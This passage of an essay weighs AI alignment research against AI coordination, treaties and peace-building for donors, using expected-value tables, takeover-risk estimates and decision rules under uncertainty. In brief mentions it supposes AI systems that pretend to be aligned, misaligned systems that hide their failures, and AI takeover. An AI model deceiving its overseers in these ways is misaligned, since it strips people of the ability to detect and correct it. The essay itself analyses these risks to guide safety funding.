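In the example of the two states at war, the same technique did much more good once negotiators had arranged a ceasefire. A donor usually has to choose a project before she knows what conditions it will be used in, so she needs a way to compare projects across several possible worlds. A possible world here is a combination of how difficult alignment turns out to be, how much political will there is to make AI safe, and how long very capable AI takes to arrive.

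### Weighting each world by its probability

For each world, the donor estimates its probability, p, and how much the project would add to the chance of a good outcome there, e. The project's expected value is

p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + p₃ × e₃ + …,

with one term for each world. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

For simplicity, the example varies only the difficulty of alignment. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) describes the two ends of the range. At the easy end, today's methods keep working all the way to superintelligence, and no system starts to seek power by accident. At the hard end, any system built with deep learning (the method behind today's leading models) develops power-seeking goals once it is superhuman, whatever its developers do. In between, the result depends on how much good research people do.

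The effects in this table are invented, in percentage points of success, and the two projects cost the same.

| | Easy | Middling | Very hard | Value at 30%, 40%, 30% | Value at 30%, 55%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment project | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.66 | 2.23 |
| Coordination project | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.85 | 1.70 |

The alignment project adds nothing if alignment is easy, because developers would succeed without it, and almost nothing if alignment is very hard, because they would probably fail anyway. The coordination project helps a little if alignment is easy, by making misuse and war less likely. It helps most if alignment is very hard, because then only an agreement to stop development can prevent a disaster.

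Coordination wins with the first set of probabilities and alignment with the second, although the donor's estimates of what each project would achieve in each world stay the same. If she keeps the easy world at 30 per cent, the projects tie when the middling world reaches about 44 per cent. She started with the middling world at 40 per cent, so a rise of only about four points is enough to change her donation.

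A single research result could do that. Suppose researchers show that a weaker model can align a stronger one even on failures nobody has a test for. The donor thinks this result was twice as likely if alignment is easy or middling as if it is very hard. Her probabilities then move from 30, 40 and 30 per cent to about 35, 47 and 18, and alignment leads by 1.92 to 1.65.

Some writers would object to the column for the easy world. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) counts specifying human objectives, and how AI systems behave once they are part of society, as part of the alignment problem. On this view, technical work should complement political work but can't replace it, so coordination may still matter a great deal when the technical part goes well. Coordination would have to add about 2.3 points in the easy world, instead of 0.5, to win with the second set of probabilities.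 That is plausible for someone who worries mainly about dictators with obedient AI, but less so for someone who worries mainly about AI takeover.

A full comparison would also vary political will and timelines, and the donor can't just multiply their separate probabilities. Suppose alignment has a 30 per cent chance of being very hard, and strong political will has a 20 per cent chance overall. If the two are independent, they occur together 6 per cent of the time. But very hard alignment might cause frightening accidents that raise the chance of strong political will to 40 per cent. The two would then occur together 12 per cent of the time, and a treaty project that works only in that combination would be worth twice as much. If misaligned systems hide their failures until it is too late, the combination could be rarer than 6 per cent.

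### Worlds where the outcome is already settled

Work does little good in a world where success or failure is almost certain. A project that raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a tenth would raise a 50 per cent chance to 52.4 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance to only 1.1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance to only 99.1 per cent. A graph of the chance of success against effort is therefore shaped like a stretched S, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, which some AI safety researchers call the logistic success curve.

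A donor therefore can't tell from the overall chance of success how much her work could achieve. Two people might both think humanity has a 50 per cent chance. One believes the outcome is finely balanced, so the project adds 2.4 percentage points. The other believes alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99 per cent chance of success, or very hard, with a 1 per cent chance. On her view, the same project adds about 0.1 points.

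Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research discuss how this affected their work in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around mid-2025. Redwood began by looking for methods that would still work on AI far beyond human ability. Shlegeris now focuses on systems that can automate AI research but are not much more capable than that, partly because he thinks the chance of disaster from that point could vary widely.

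Greenblatt used to imagine a leading company that would spend a reasonable part of its budget on safety and accept perhaps a year of delay. He now thinks more about companies where about ten people care enough to act. He mentions, but does not accept, the objection that nobody can influence the outcome in worlds with such companies, because things go well if alignment is trivial and badly if it is at all difficult. A donor who accepts this objection should put little money into work designed for such companies.

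### Greenblatt's five plans

A few months later, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) set out five plans, ordered by how much political will each needs.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI become more capable slowly |
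| B | The American government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead over rivals and use it for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Use its lead to prepare a quick and perhaps clumsy handover to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

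In a handover, people let AI systems take over work such as safety research, so they need to trust those systems first. According to an online summary of the post, the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E.

Plan A is by far the safest, yet Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D. One reason to do so is that work designed for Plan A can remove at most the 7 points of risk that remain there. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 10 per cent chance of happening. A project that removed all 7 points would then lower the overall risk by 0.7 points. If Plan D had a 40 per cent chance, a project that lowered the risk there by only 2 points would lower the overall risk slightly more, by 0.8 points.

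A project that raised the odds of success by a tenth would add about 1.8 percentage points to the probability of success under Plan E, compared with 0.6 under Plan A. But a technical project would probably not raise the odds that much under Plan E, because almost nobody inside the companies would use the results. Under Plans C and D, serious risk remains and some people are in a position to remove it, so Greenblatt stresses the role of company staff and leaders.

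This reasoning takes the probability of each plan as given. Political work can change those probabilities, and a donor who leaves this out will undervalue it. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by

0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 points.

A campaign that did this would be worth almost as much as either of the projects above. It would have to take people who would otherwise have made no effort all the way to a strong international agreement, though it would not have to make Plan A likely. Most successful campaigns would probably move the world by one step, for example by persuading a company to spend its lead on safety when it would otherwise have relied on a small team. One step is worth less, but the campaigner may have to convince only a few executives.

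Political will also changes with events. In the podcast, Greenblatt was surprised that no company would promise to be very safe if every other company was too. He suggested capping the risk of takeover at 1 per cent, and thought companies would give up little by making the promise because they could expect never to have to keep it. Since then, Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause that included every competitor, and Anthropic has delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a little less than the two months at the bottom of the range for Plan C. A delay in 2026 also doesn't show that a company would hold back later, when its AI could do most of its research and a rival was close behind. A donor might reasonably consider Plan C somewhat more likely than she would have in 2025, and Plan A about as likely as before.

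### Strategies for easy and hard alignment

Greenblatt's plans differ mainly in political will. Martin and colleagues instead ask which strategy governments should pursue at each level of alignment difficulty, depending on how soon AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They compare three strategies:

- In cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers a lead. These developers use aligned AI for defence, for instance against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, before dangerous AI spreads.
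- In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first, so that it can stop anyone else from misusing the technology.
- In a global moratorium, countries agree to slow or stop the most advanced development until alignment, governance or defences have caught up.

Their recommendations are roughly these:

| Time until such AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
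|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | Possibly a moratorium | Possibly a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with more sophisticated rules, or sometimes strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

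If alignment is easy and there is plenty of time, ordinary regulation can improve gradually, as it has for other powerful technologies. If timelines are shorter than five years, Martin and colleagues expect racing to make cooperation difficult and dangerous abilities to reach criminals before society has defences, so they see more value in one strong, accountable project. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds the AI, because nobody could control it. They still prefer cooperation in that case when timelines are long, because people would have decades to make a breakthrough and could benefit from weaker AI in the meantime.

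Moderately difficult alignment is the case they think most needs further study. Systems might pretend to be aligned in this case, and a regulator could find it hard to tell which ones were pretending. Better alignment research would also do the most good here, because it could give the regulator a reliable test. At the two extremes, the strategies depend more on political decisions about who may develop AI, if alignment is easy, or whether anyone may, if it is very hard.

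The recommendations do not account for how likely governments are to follow each strategy. Martin and colleagues assume that all three are possible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. They separately judge cooperative development the easiest to bring about, then strategic advantage, then a moratorium. A donor has to weight the benefit of each strategy by the chance that a grant would bring it about. Suppose alignment is very hard, a moratorium would add 30 points of success, and cooperative development would add five. A grant with a one in 100 chance of bringing about the moratorium would be worth 0.3 points, while the same grant spent on cooperative development, with a one in ten chance of bringing it about, would be worth 0.5.

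It also matters how easily governments could change course if they turned out to be wrong. They could turn cooperative development into a moratorium by tightening the rules in steps. They could also end a moratorium, though AI might then advance suddenly if chips had kept improving. A race is much harder to leave, because once it has begun, rivals have less reason to trust one another. So someone unsure about the difficulty of alignment has a reason to avoid strategic advantage, even if it looks slightly better on average.

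Barnett and Scher reach a firmer conclusion because they consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon. They rate the risks of four scenarios, one of which is the worldwide halt described earlier. In the US National Project, the American government races for control of AI, much as in the strategic advantage scenario. In Light-Touch, the government continues today's limited regulation of private companies. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold AI back by threatening to damage one another's projects.

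| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher recommend the halt. It still comes out safest if someone who thinks alignment is easy ignores the loss-of-control column, because it does at least as well as every alternative on each of the other three risks. They also argue that people who doubt the danger of misalignment should still want an Off Switch, since the ability to monitor and restrict AI would help against terrorism and instability between states.

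Yet Martin and colleagues don't recommend a moratorium when alignment is easy and timelines are long. The main reason is that a moratorium gives up benefits that aligned AI could bring, which a table of risks leaves out. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits and difficult implementation as drawbacks of a halt, and say that it is not a complete strategy, because the world would still need a safe way to resume, which could take decades of research. If alignment is very hard, the two analyses agree unless timelines are very long. If it is easy, a donor who follows Barnett and Scher would fund the capacity to halt as insurance, while one who follows Martin and colleagues would fund better rules and defences, unless she expects AI within a few years.

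Neither analysis treats the scenarios as permanent. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could stay stable. Governments will probably want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces. Threat of Sabotage needs an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage one another's projects. A donor who supports work for either scenario should therefore ask whether that work would still be useful after governments moved to another scenario.

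### How long a project has before AI arrives

Some alignment projects and AI agreements could help sooner than others, as with the peace projects discussed earlier. Timelines therefore affect the choice of projects within each field as well as the choice between fields.

Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, that we are nearsighted about the future. Someone might spend ten years on AI safety and then discover that she had chosen the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have known more if she had waited. Ord thought that specific research done decades too early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

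Four things can make early work more valuable:

- Changing direction helps more if it happens before people have gone far the wrong way.
- Skills, influence and better organisation last, so someone who gains them early can use them for longer.
- Early work can attract more people and money. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

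In 2014 he concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly building the field and choosing its direction, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Readers replied that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, that people learn from trying things, and that the movement might fall apart before it started direct work.

The 2014 essay relied on a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his own median for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The definitions differ, but the main change is that the date is now 12 years away instead of 26. By the essay's reasoning, direct research has become more valuable because people can now see the systems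 they need to make safe.

Ord is very unsure when transformative AI will arrive, and gives an 80 per cent chance that it will be between three and 100 years from now. The table gives rough examples of what could be ready in time if it comes soon or late.

| Time to pay off | Alignment research | AI coordination | Peace and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | Fix known failures in current agents and write tests for them | Draft an incident law or set up a reporting channel | Set up a crisis hotline |
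| 5 to 10 years | Found a research field or train doctoral students | Develop and test ways to verify a limit | Build trust through regular dialogues |
| About 20 years | Solve problems that need many steps of basic research | Turn a first agreement into a lasting institution | Reform education or international bodies |

A project that is useful only if it is ready before transformative AI arrives should lose value in proportion to the chance that it will be finished too late. Ord applies this to writing a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have if he ignored AI. A project that takes 12 years keeps half. It is still a better choice than a two-year project if it would do about twice as much good when it succeeds.

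The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI sooner. According to Ord, in early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 27 per cent chance of AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, and an even chance by 2030. He left about a one in ten chance that it would take more than 25 years. On these figures, a two-year project keeps roughly three quarters of its value and a 25-year project keeps a tenth, so the slow project would have to do more than seven times as much good. Few slow treaties or reforms could do that much more good than a quick technical project that was equally likely to succeed. But slow alignment research loses just as much value to delay, and a quick agreement on incident reports would lose little.

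Another reason to prepare for early arrival is that safety work will be more neglected if AI arrives soon. Suppose people will have done 1,000 researcher-years of safety work if AI arrives soon and 10,000 if it arrives late. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year does ten times as much good in the early world. If the early world has a 20 per cent chance, work that helps only there is worth 2.5 times as much as work that helps only in the late one (0.2 × 10 against 0.8 × 1). A reader of Ord's 2014 essay objected to similar reasoning, arguing that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only harder ones for everyone else, so the advantage cancels out. The objection is correct if the others still have time to do the work, but the reader accepted that it doesn't apply if AI arrives before they start.

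Ord agrees that governments and universities should prepare more for AI arriving early, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be focusing on that possibility too much. They hear many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

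The later AI arrives, the less the world will look like today's. By 2035, Ord notes, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. A treaty campaign built around the present American and Chinese presidents would lose most of its value. Trained people, money and a reputation for honesty would keep more of their value, because they could help with whichever problem proved most important. Campaigners can lose that reputation, though, if they predict a disaster in a particular year and it doesn't happen.

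### Acting as if one can win

People who expect to fail sometimes advise each other to act as if they lived in a world where they could still succeed. Similarly, a card player who needs one particular card to win plays as if she will get it, because her choices make no difference otherwise.

The advice is sound for choosing between projects that matter only in the same worlds. Suppose a strong treaty is possible in 3 per cent of worlds, and only in those worlds would two campaigns have any effect. One would raise the chance of success there by 20 percentage points and the other by 10. Across all worlds, the first is worth 0.6 points and the second 0.3. The first would still be twice as good if the treaty were possible in 1 per cent of worlds or in 30.

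Comparing the campaign with a project that works in other worlds requires accounting for the 3 per cent chance that the treaty is possible. A method for small safety teams inside AI companies might add only two points, but do so in 40 per cent of worlds. Its expected value is then 0.8 points, more than that of the better treaty campaign, even though it looks ten times less effective to someone who assumes that the treaty is possible.

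She may also overlook harm in the worlds she has stopped thinking about. If the better campaign made officials slightly more hostile to all AI safety rules, and this lowered the chance of success by half a point in the other 97 per cent of worlds, the campaign would lose about 0.49 of its 0.6 points.

Each convenient assumption a donor makes lowers the chance that all of them are true. She might assume that governments will cooperate, because otherwise a treaty is hopeless; that alignment is moderately difficult, because otherwise research is pointless; and that she has at least ten years, because otherwise neither the treaty nor the research will be ready. If these assumptions are independent and have probabilities of 20, 40 and 50 per cent, the chance that all three are true is only 4 per cent.

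Planning only for the most likely world is a related mistake. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later. Someone who planned only for the next term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

People also disagree about whether success is rare enough for the advice to apply. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* favours a playbook of separate actions over a plan, because a plan suggests that we fail by default unless several unlikely things go right. It argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. If so, takeover can be avoided in many different worlds, and a donor needn't bet everything on one of them. Greenblatt's figures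 also support this view, since even a 75 per cent risk of takeover under Plan E leaves a 25 per cent chance of avoiding it.

Barnett and Scher think that avoiding disaster depends much more on a halt. A donor who is certain of this view should support work on a halt, however unlikely it is to succeed, because no other AI project would help. But a little doubt can change this. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in the view, and thinks that if it is right, a grant for a halt would add 0.1 points of success and a grant to a safety team inside a company would add nothing. If it is wrong, she thinks the safety team would add two points and the work on a halt nothing. The expected gain is then 0.2 points from the team and 0.09 from the work on a halt, so she should fund the team even though she thinks it will probably achieve nothing. To favour the halt, she would have to be more than 95 per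 cent confident in Barnett and Scher's view, or find a halt project that would add more than twice as many points.

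## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

In the previous section's first example, a donor moved her money from coordination to alignment research when the chance of the middling world, where alignment is hard but achievable, rose by about four percentage points. Nobody knows that chance to within four points. Reasonable people could differ by a factor of five about what a treaty campaign can achieve, and they disagree about whether friendlier great powers would make AI safer or only make it arrive sooner. Any of these disagreements can reverse the ranking of the two causes.

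### Ordinary uncertainty and cluelessness

Someone who bets on a fair die is uncertain about the result but knows the chances. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asks what we should do when we don't know the chances. She starts with a case where she considers the uncertainty harmless. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, one of whom could become a dictator. But leaving her at the kerb could just as easily lead to a dictator, so the two possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that even such simple cases are more troubling than Greaves believes.

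Her main concern is what she calls complex cluelessness. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of its alternative, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving out bed nets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel.

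The choice between alignment and coordination fits her description. An agreement might give researchers more time, or it might let the least careful developer take the lead. A better way to control AI might prevent a takeover but could also help a dictator.

Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of one. For example, a donor might regard anything from 30 to 55 per cent as credible. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, prefers a single probability that could easily change. With a single probability, even a fragile one, the donor can still work out what to do today, which may not be possible with a range.

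In an example from *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), a donation to a malaria charity is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a donation to a charity that grants wishes to sick children is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of depletion is 30 per cent after the wish donation but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent after the malaria donation. In total, the malaria donation is worth between −60 and 15 and the wish donation is worth 6, so neither is clearly better.

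Kollin and colleagues propose setting aside, or "bracketing", the effects about which we are clueless and deciding on the basis of the rest. In the example, this favours the malaria charity by 10 to 1. They think bracketing generally favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future, though they acknowledge that it can produce circular rankings. A donor who followed their proposal could still fund alignment research for the sake of people alive today, if she was confident enough that it lowered their risk of dying in a takeover.

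### Four rules on one table

The table below repeats the previous section's example, except that the coordination project now does slight harm if alignment is easy, because it slows down careful developers for no benefit. The figures are invented and show percentage points of success.

| | Easy | Middling | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment project | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Coordination project | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |

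The donor gives the easy world a 30 per cent chance. Her best guess for the middling world is 40 per cent, but she finds anything from 30 to 55 per cent credible. The remaining probability goes to the very hard world. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) sets out the first three rules below, and Kollin and colleagues use the fourth.

| Rule | Alignment project | Coordination project | Choice |
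|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value on a best guess | 1.66 | 1.55 | Alignment |
| Best worst case | 0 | −0.5 | Alignment |
| Least regret | 2.8 | 2 | Coordination |
| Better on every credible estimate | 1.28 to 2.23 | 1.40 to 1.65 | Neither |

A best guess can be arbitrary. The two projects tie when the middling world has about a 38 per cent chance. A donor who estimates 40 per cent and another who estimates 37 will fund different fields, and perhaps neither can explain why she chose her number.

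Under the second rule, maximin, the donor compares projects only by their worst possible results. This can be far too cautious, because it leaves out coordination's 2.8-point lead in the very hard world. If she could also keep her money, which changes nothing in any world, maximin would rule out the coordination project even if the easy world had a one in a million chance. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that a government using maximin would likewise keep a familiar policy over a new one with a lower worst case, whatever the evidence.

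Regret is the difference between what a project achieves in a world and what the best available project would have achieved there. The alignment project's regret is 2.8 points in the very hard world. The coordination project's regret is highest in the middling world, at 2 points, so its maximum regret is lower. This rule is attractive because, as *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains, a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best one in every possible state of the world.

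But least regret still relies on implicit probabilities. With two projects, it gives the same answer as expected value would if the two worlds with the largest regrets were equally likely and no others were possible. Here, that means giving the middling and very hard worlds a 50 per cent chance each. A donor who thinks the very hard world is unlikely has no reason to accept those odds.

The fourth rule ranks one project above the other only if it does at least as well on every credible estimate and better on some. Coordination leads by 1.65 to 1.28 if the middling world has a 30 per cent chance, but alignment leads by 2.23 to 1.40 if it has a 55 per cent chance, so the donor may choose either. Greaves also considers a stricter version that would rule out both projects, because it permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any estimate.

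A single outlier can block a verdict under the fourth rule. If the donor's range ran from 40 to 55 per cent, alignment would win on every estimate, but adding 37 per cent to the range would leave her with no preference. *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, which reports on a 2026 essay contest, describes a proposal to measure degrees of preference instead:

(difference between the midpoints of the two ranges) ÷ (sum of half their widths).

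A score of 1 means that the ranges of expected value only just touch. With probabilities from 40 to 55 per cent, alignment scores about 1.3. Extending the range down to 37 per cent lowers the score to 0.9, which weakens her preference without eliminating it. One of the contest's judges liked the idea but doubted that anyone could say where such ranges begin and end. In this example, moving the lower limit from 40 to 30 per cent cuts the score to under 0.4.

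### Possibilities nobody has listed

All four rules rely on the donor's list of worlds. Manski points out that decision theory covers only "known unknowns" and leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of. Some of these can matter a lot. In 2013, for example, Tomasik and his readers worried about verification without foreseeing that AI's need for specialised chips would make inspection easier.

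Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also called *Cluelessness*, draws a drastic conclusion from such gaps. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action for impartial reasons, we must expect that a much better-informed version of ourselves would find its total consequences better.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say what that better-informed self would find.
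3. Our understanding of the consequences across the whole future is in fact that coarse.

If he is right, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action over another. People could still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

An obvious reply is that we can ignore the unknown effects because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery should change what we expect of the effects we haven't discovered, and that nothing guarantees an exact balance. *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends ignoring them for practical reasons and recommends giving more weight to simple, robust arguments. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post argued that if cluelessness gives us no reason to do anything else, we may as well do what we would have done anyway. The contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni,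 found none persuasive enough to win the top prize of up to $50,000.

This argument applies equally to alignment and coordination, so it doesn't favour either. It matters more for deciding whether to work on either one instead of, say, malaria. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint without peer review, reaches a similar result with a narrower argument. It concludes that if we are deeply ignorant of whether the long-term future will be good or bad overall, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than certain global-health charities. A donor who accepts this should discount both kinds of AI work, except where the work protects people alive now or makes the future better rather than just longer.

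### Whether peace is a robust choice

Many people respond to deep uncertainty by looking for work that helps under most assumptions, and they often choose peace. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), a Spanish essay on the ethics of the long-term future, recommends responding to cluelessness with robustly good strategies, such as greater international cooperation. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post doubted that the possible harms of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the intuitive benefits.

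However, counting assumptions is a poor test, because one of them may matter more than all the rest. If a project adds 0.1 points under nine of ten equally likely assumptions and takes away 2 under the tenth, it does harm on average. Peace might do harm in this way if it speeds up AI. On the rough figures used earlier, bringing superintelligence forward by 20 months would cancel the whole benefit of abolishing great-power war. The argument that peace would have been a good choice in 1800 doesn't remove this worry, because nobody then was close to building a technology that might escape human control.

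The claim of robustness is much stronger for kinds of cooperation that do little to speed up AI, such as crisis hotlines and channels for reporting AI accidents. These could prevent a disaster whether alignment is easy or hard. A donor can reasonably call a hotline robust, but would need more evidence to say the same of peace in general.

Even a robust project may achieve too little to be the best choice. Suppose a hotline adds 0.1 points in each of the three worlds. The alignment project adds nothing in the easy world but 4 points in the middling one, so it has the higher expected value whenever the middling world has a chance of more than 2.5 per cent. The donor's lowest credible estimate of that chance is 30 per cent. Alignment therefore has the higher expected value on every credible estimate, although only the hotline helps in every world.

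Robustness is worth more if the rival project might do harm. Suppose all credible estimates put the hotline's expected effect between 0.1 and 0.2 points, and another project's between −1 and 3. The fourth rule gives no preference between the two, but only the hotline is better than doing nothing on every estimate. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it has a reason to choose the hotline, even though this means giving up a possible gain of nearly 3 points.

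### When to divide the money

Funders who are unsure which project is best should still give each additional dollar to the project where they expect it to do the most good. They often divide their money because of this uncertainty, but uncertainty alone is not a good reason to do so. There are better reasons for dividing money, and they lead to different divisions.

With diminishing returns, a large enough grant eliminates a field's advantage. In the earlier invented example, coordination had a 2.4-fold advantage over alignment research, which disappears once yearly spending on coordination rises from $50 million to $120 million. A donor with less than $70 million should therefore give all of it to coordination. A donor with more should give the first $70 million to coordination and split the rest, with about four dollars going to alignment for every dollar to coordination.

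If two projects are complements, such as a cheaper safeguard and a campaign to make companies adopt it, a funder may have to pay for both unless she has checked that somebody else is paying for one.

Small grants to both fields can also show which deserves more money. Suppose two projects each have an even chance of producing either three units of benefit per million dollars or one. A donor who puts $10 million into either project expects 20 units. If she first gives each $1 million and then puts the remaining $8 million into the better one, she expects 24. This works only if she can see the difference in time, which is more likely with a new training method than with a dialogue between governments. The post *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* expresses doubt that cluelessness could be so pervasive that even basic learning would be unjustified.

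A donor who is unsure which values matter most might divide her budget between them. If she is 60 per cent confident that preventing takeover matters most and 40 per cent confident that preventing tyranny does, she could spend 60 per cent of her budget on the first and 40 per cent on the second. This treats her values fairly, but it may be inefficient, because a single project, such as testing AI systems for secret loyalty to one leader, might serve both goals better than two projects chosen separately.

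Aversion to risk is more controversial. An investor spreads her money because losing half her savings would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help. An altruist, by contrast, helps many different people, and saving a second thousand lives matters as much as saving the first. On that view, an altruist should prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving 2,100 lives to the certainty of saving 1,000. Others think altruists can reasonably accept a lower expected benefit to avoid the risk of achieving nothing. Greaves observes that many donors hedge by giving less than they would if they felt sure their donations did good.

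Another argument for dividing the money, from Manski, is that it limits the damage from choosing wrongly. If the effects in the table grow in proportion to the money spent, then under the least-regret rule 42 per cent goes to alignment and 58 per cent to coordination. This split reduces maximum regret from 2 points to less than 1.2. On the donor's best guess, it scores only 0.06 points lower than giving everything to alignment. But Manski is writing about planners who decide for a whole population, while a small donor only adds to a total that many other people have already divided.

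### A programmer and a diplomat

Donors can give the same dollar to either field, but people can't move their skills between fields as easily. The table shows how many units of progress a hypothetical programmer and diplomat would each make in a year of work on each problem.

| | Alignment | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | 4 |
| Diplomat | 1 | 3 |

The programmer is better at both jobs, perhaps because he is unusually persuasive. But if a unit of coordination is worth two units of alignment, his year is worth 10 in alignment and 8 in coordination, so he does more good in alignment. The diplomat's year is worth 6 in coordination and 1 in alignment. The choice of job depends on comparative advantage, meaning how much of one kind of progress a person gives up to make the other.

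The programmer should switch only if a unit of coordination is worth more than 2.5 units of alignment, and the diplomat only if it is worth less than a third of a unit of alignment. Between those limits, they can disagree about which field matters more and still both be in the right job. This makes career choices less sensitive than donations to the disputed probabilities.

The jobs on offer also matter. If the programmer could build tools for verifying a treaty, he might make 8 units of progress in coordination instead of 4, and should then switch if a unit is worth more than 1.25. People who compare only research with diplomacy may miss such jobs.

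### Questions for two rival proposals

A funder with two proposals in front of her can ask the same questions about each:

1. What would this money pay for that nobody else would, and how soon?
2. How hard does alignment have to be, and how willing do governments and companies have to be, for the project to help?
3. Will the results be ready before the systems they are meant for?
4. Does success depend on another project, and is anybody funding it?
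5. Who has to adopt the results, and could the most reckless developers ignore them?
6. Would developers or states respond by going faster?
7. How could the project do harm, and who could stop it if it did?
8. Which bad outcome does it prevent, and would the funder still prefer it if she cared more about a different one?
9. How far would her estimates have to move to reverse the ranking, and does she find estimates that far away credible?
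10. What could she observe within two years that would show she had chosen wrongly?

If the answer to the ninth question is that a small change would reverse the ranking, she should probably spend less time refining the comparison and more on the quality of the people behind each proposal. For the tenth, it is best to write the answer down beforehand, since almost any event can look like support for work she already funds. Some observations that should change the balance are these:

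| Observation | Where effort should move |
|---|---|
| A method keeps working on more capable models, even for failures nobody had a test for | Alignment research |
| New models keep bringing back misbehaviour that developers thought they had fixed | Coordination |
| In trials, inspectors reliably find hidden training runs without learning trade secrets | Coordination |
| The United States and China refuse all inspections even after a serious AI accident | Alignment research, especially safeguards cheap enough for companies to adopt unasked |
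| Careful companies lose ground to rivals that ignore published safeguards | Laws and agreements that bind every company |
| AI agents take over most alignment research that has a clear score | Test design, verification and political work |
| A crisis brings two leading AI powers close to war | Peace-building, especially crisis channels between them |
| Funding for one field doubles while the other stands still | The other field |

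How quickly a funder should respond to new evidence depends on her decision rule. Suppose the donor with the two projects sees old misbehaviour return in a new model, and considers this twice as likely if alignment is very hard as if it is easy or middling. Her best guess for easy, middling and very hard moves from 30, 40 and 30 per cent to about 23, 31 and 46. If she acts on that best guess, coordination now leads by 1.9 points to 1.3. If she requires a project to be better on every credible estimate, she needs a second, independent observation of the same strength before she can choose coordination. If she chooses the project with the best worst case or the smallest maximum regret, an observation will change her choice only if it rules out one of the three worlds.
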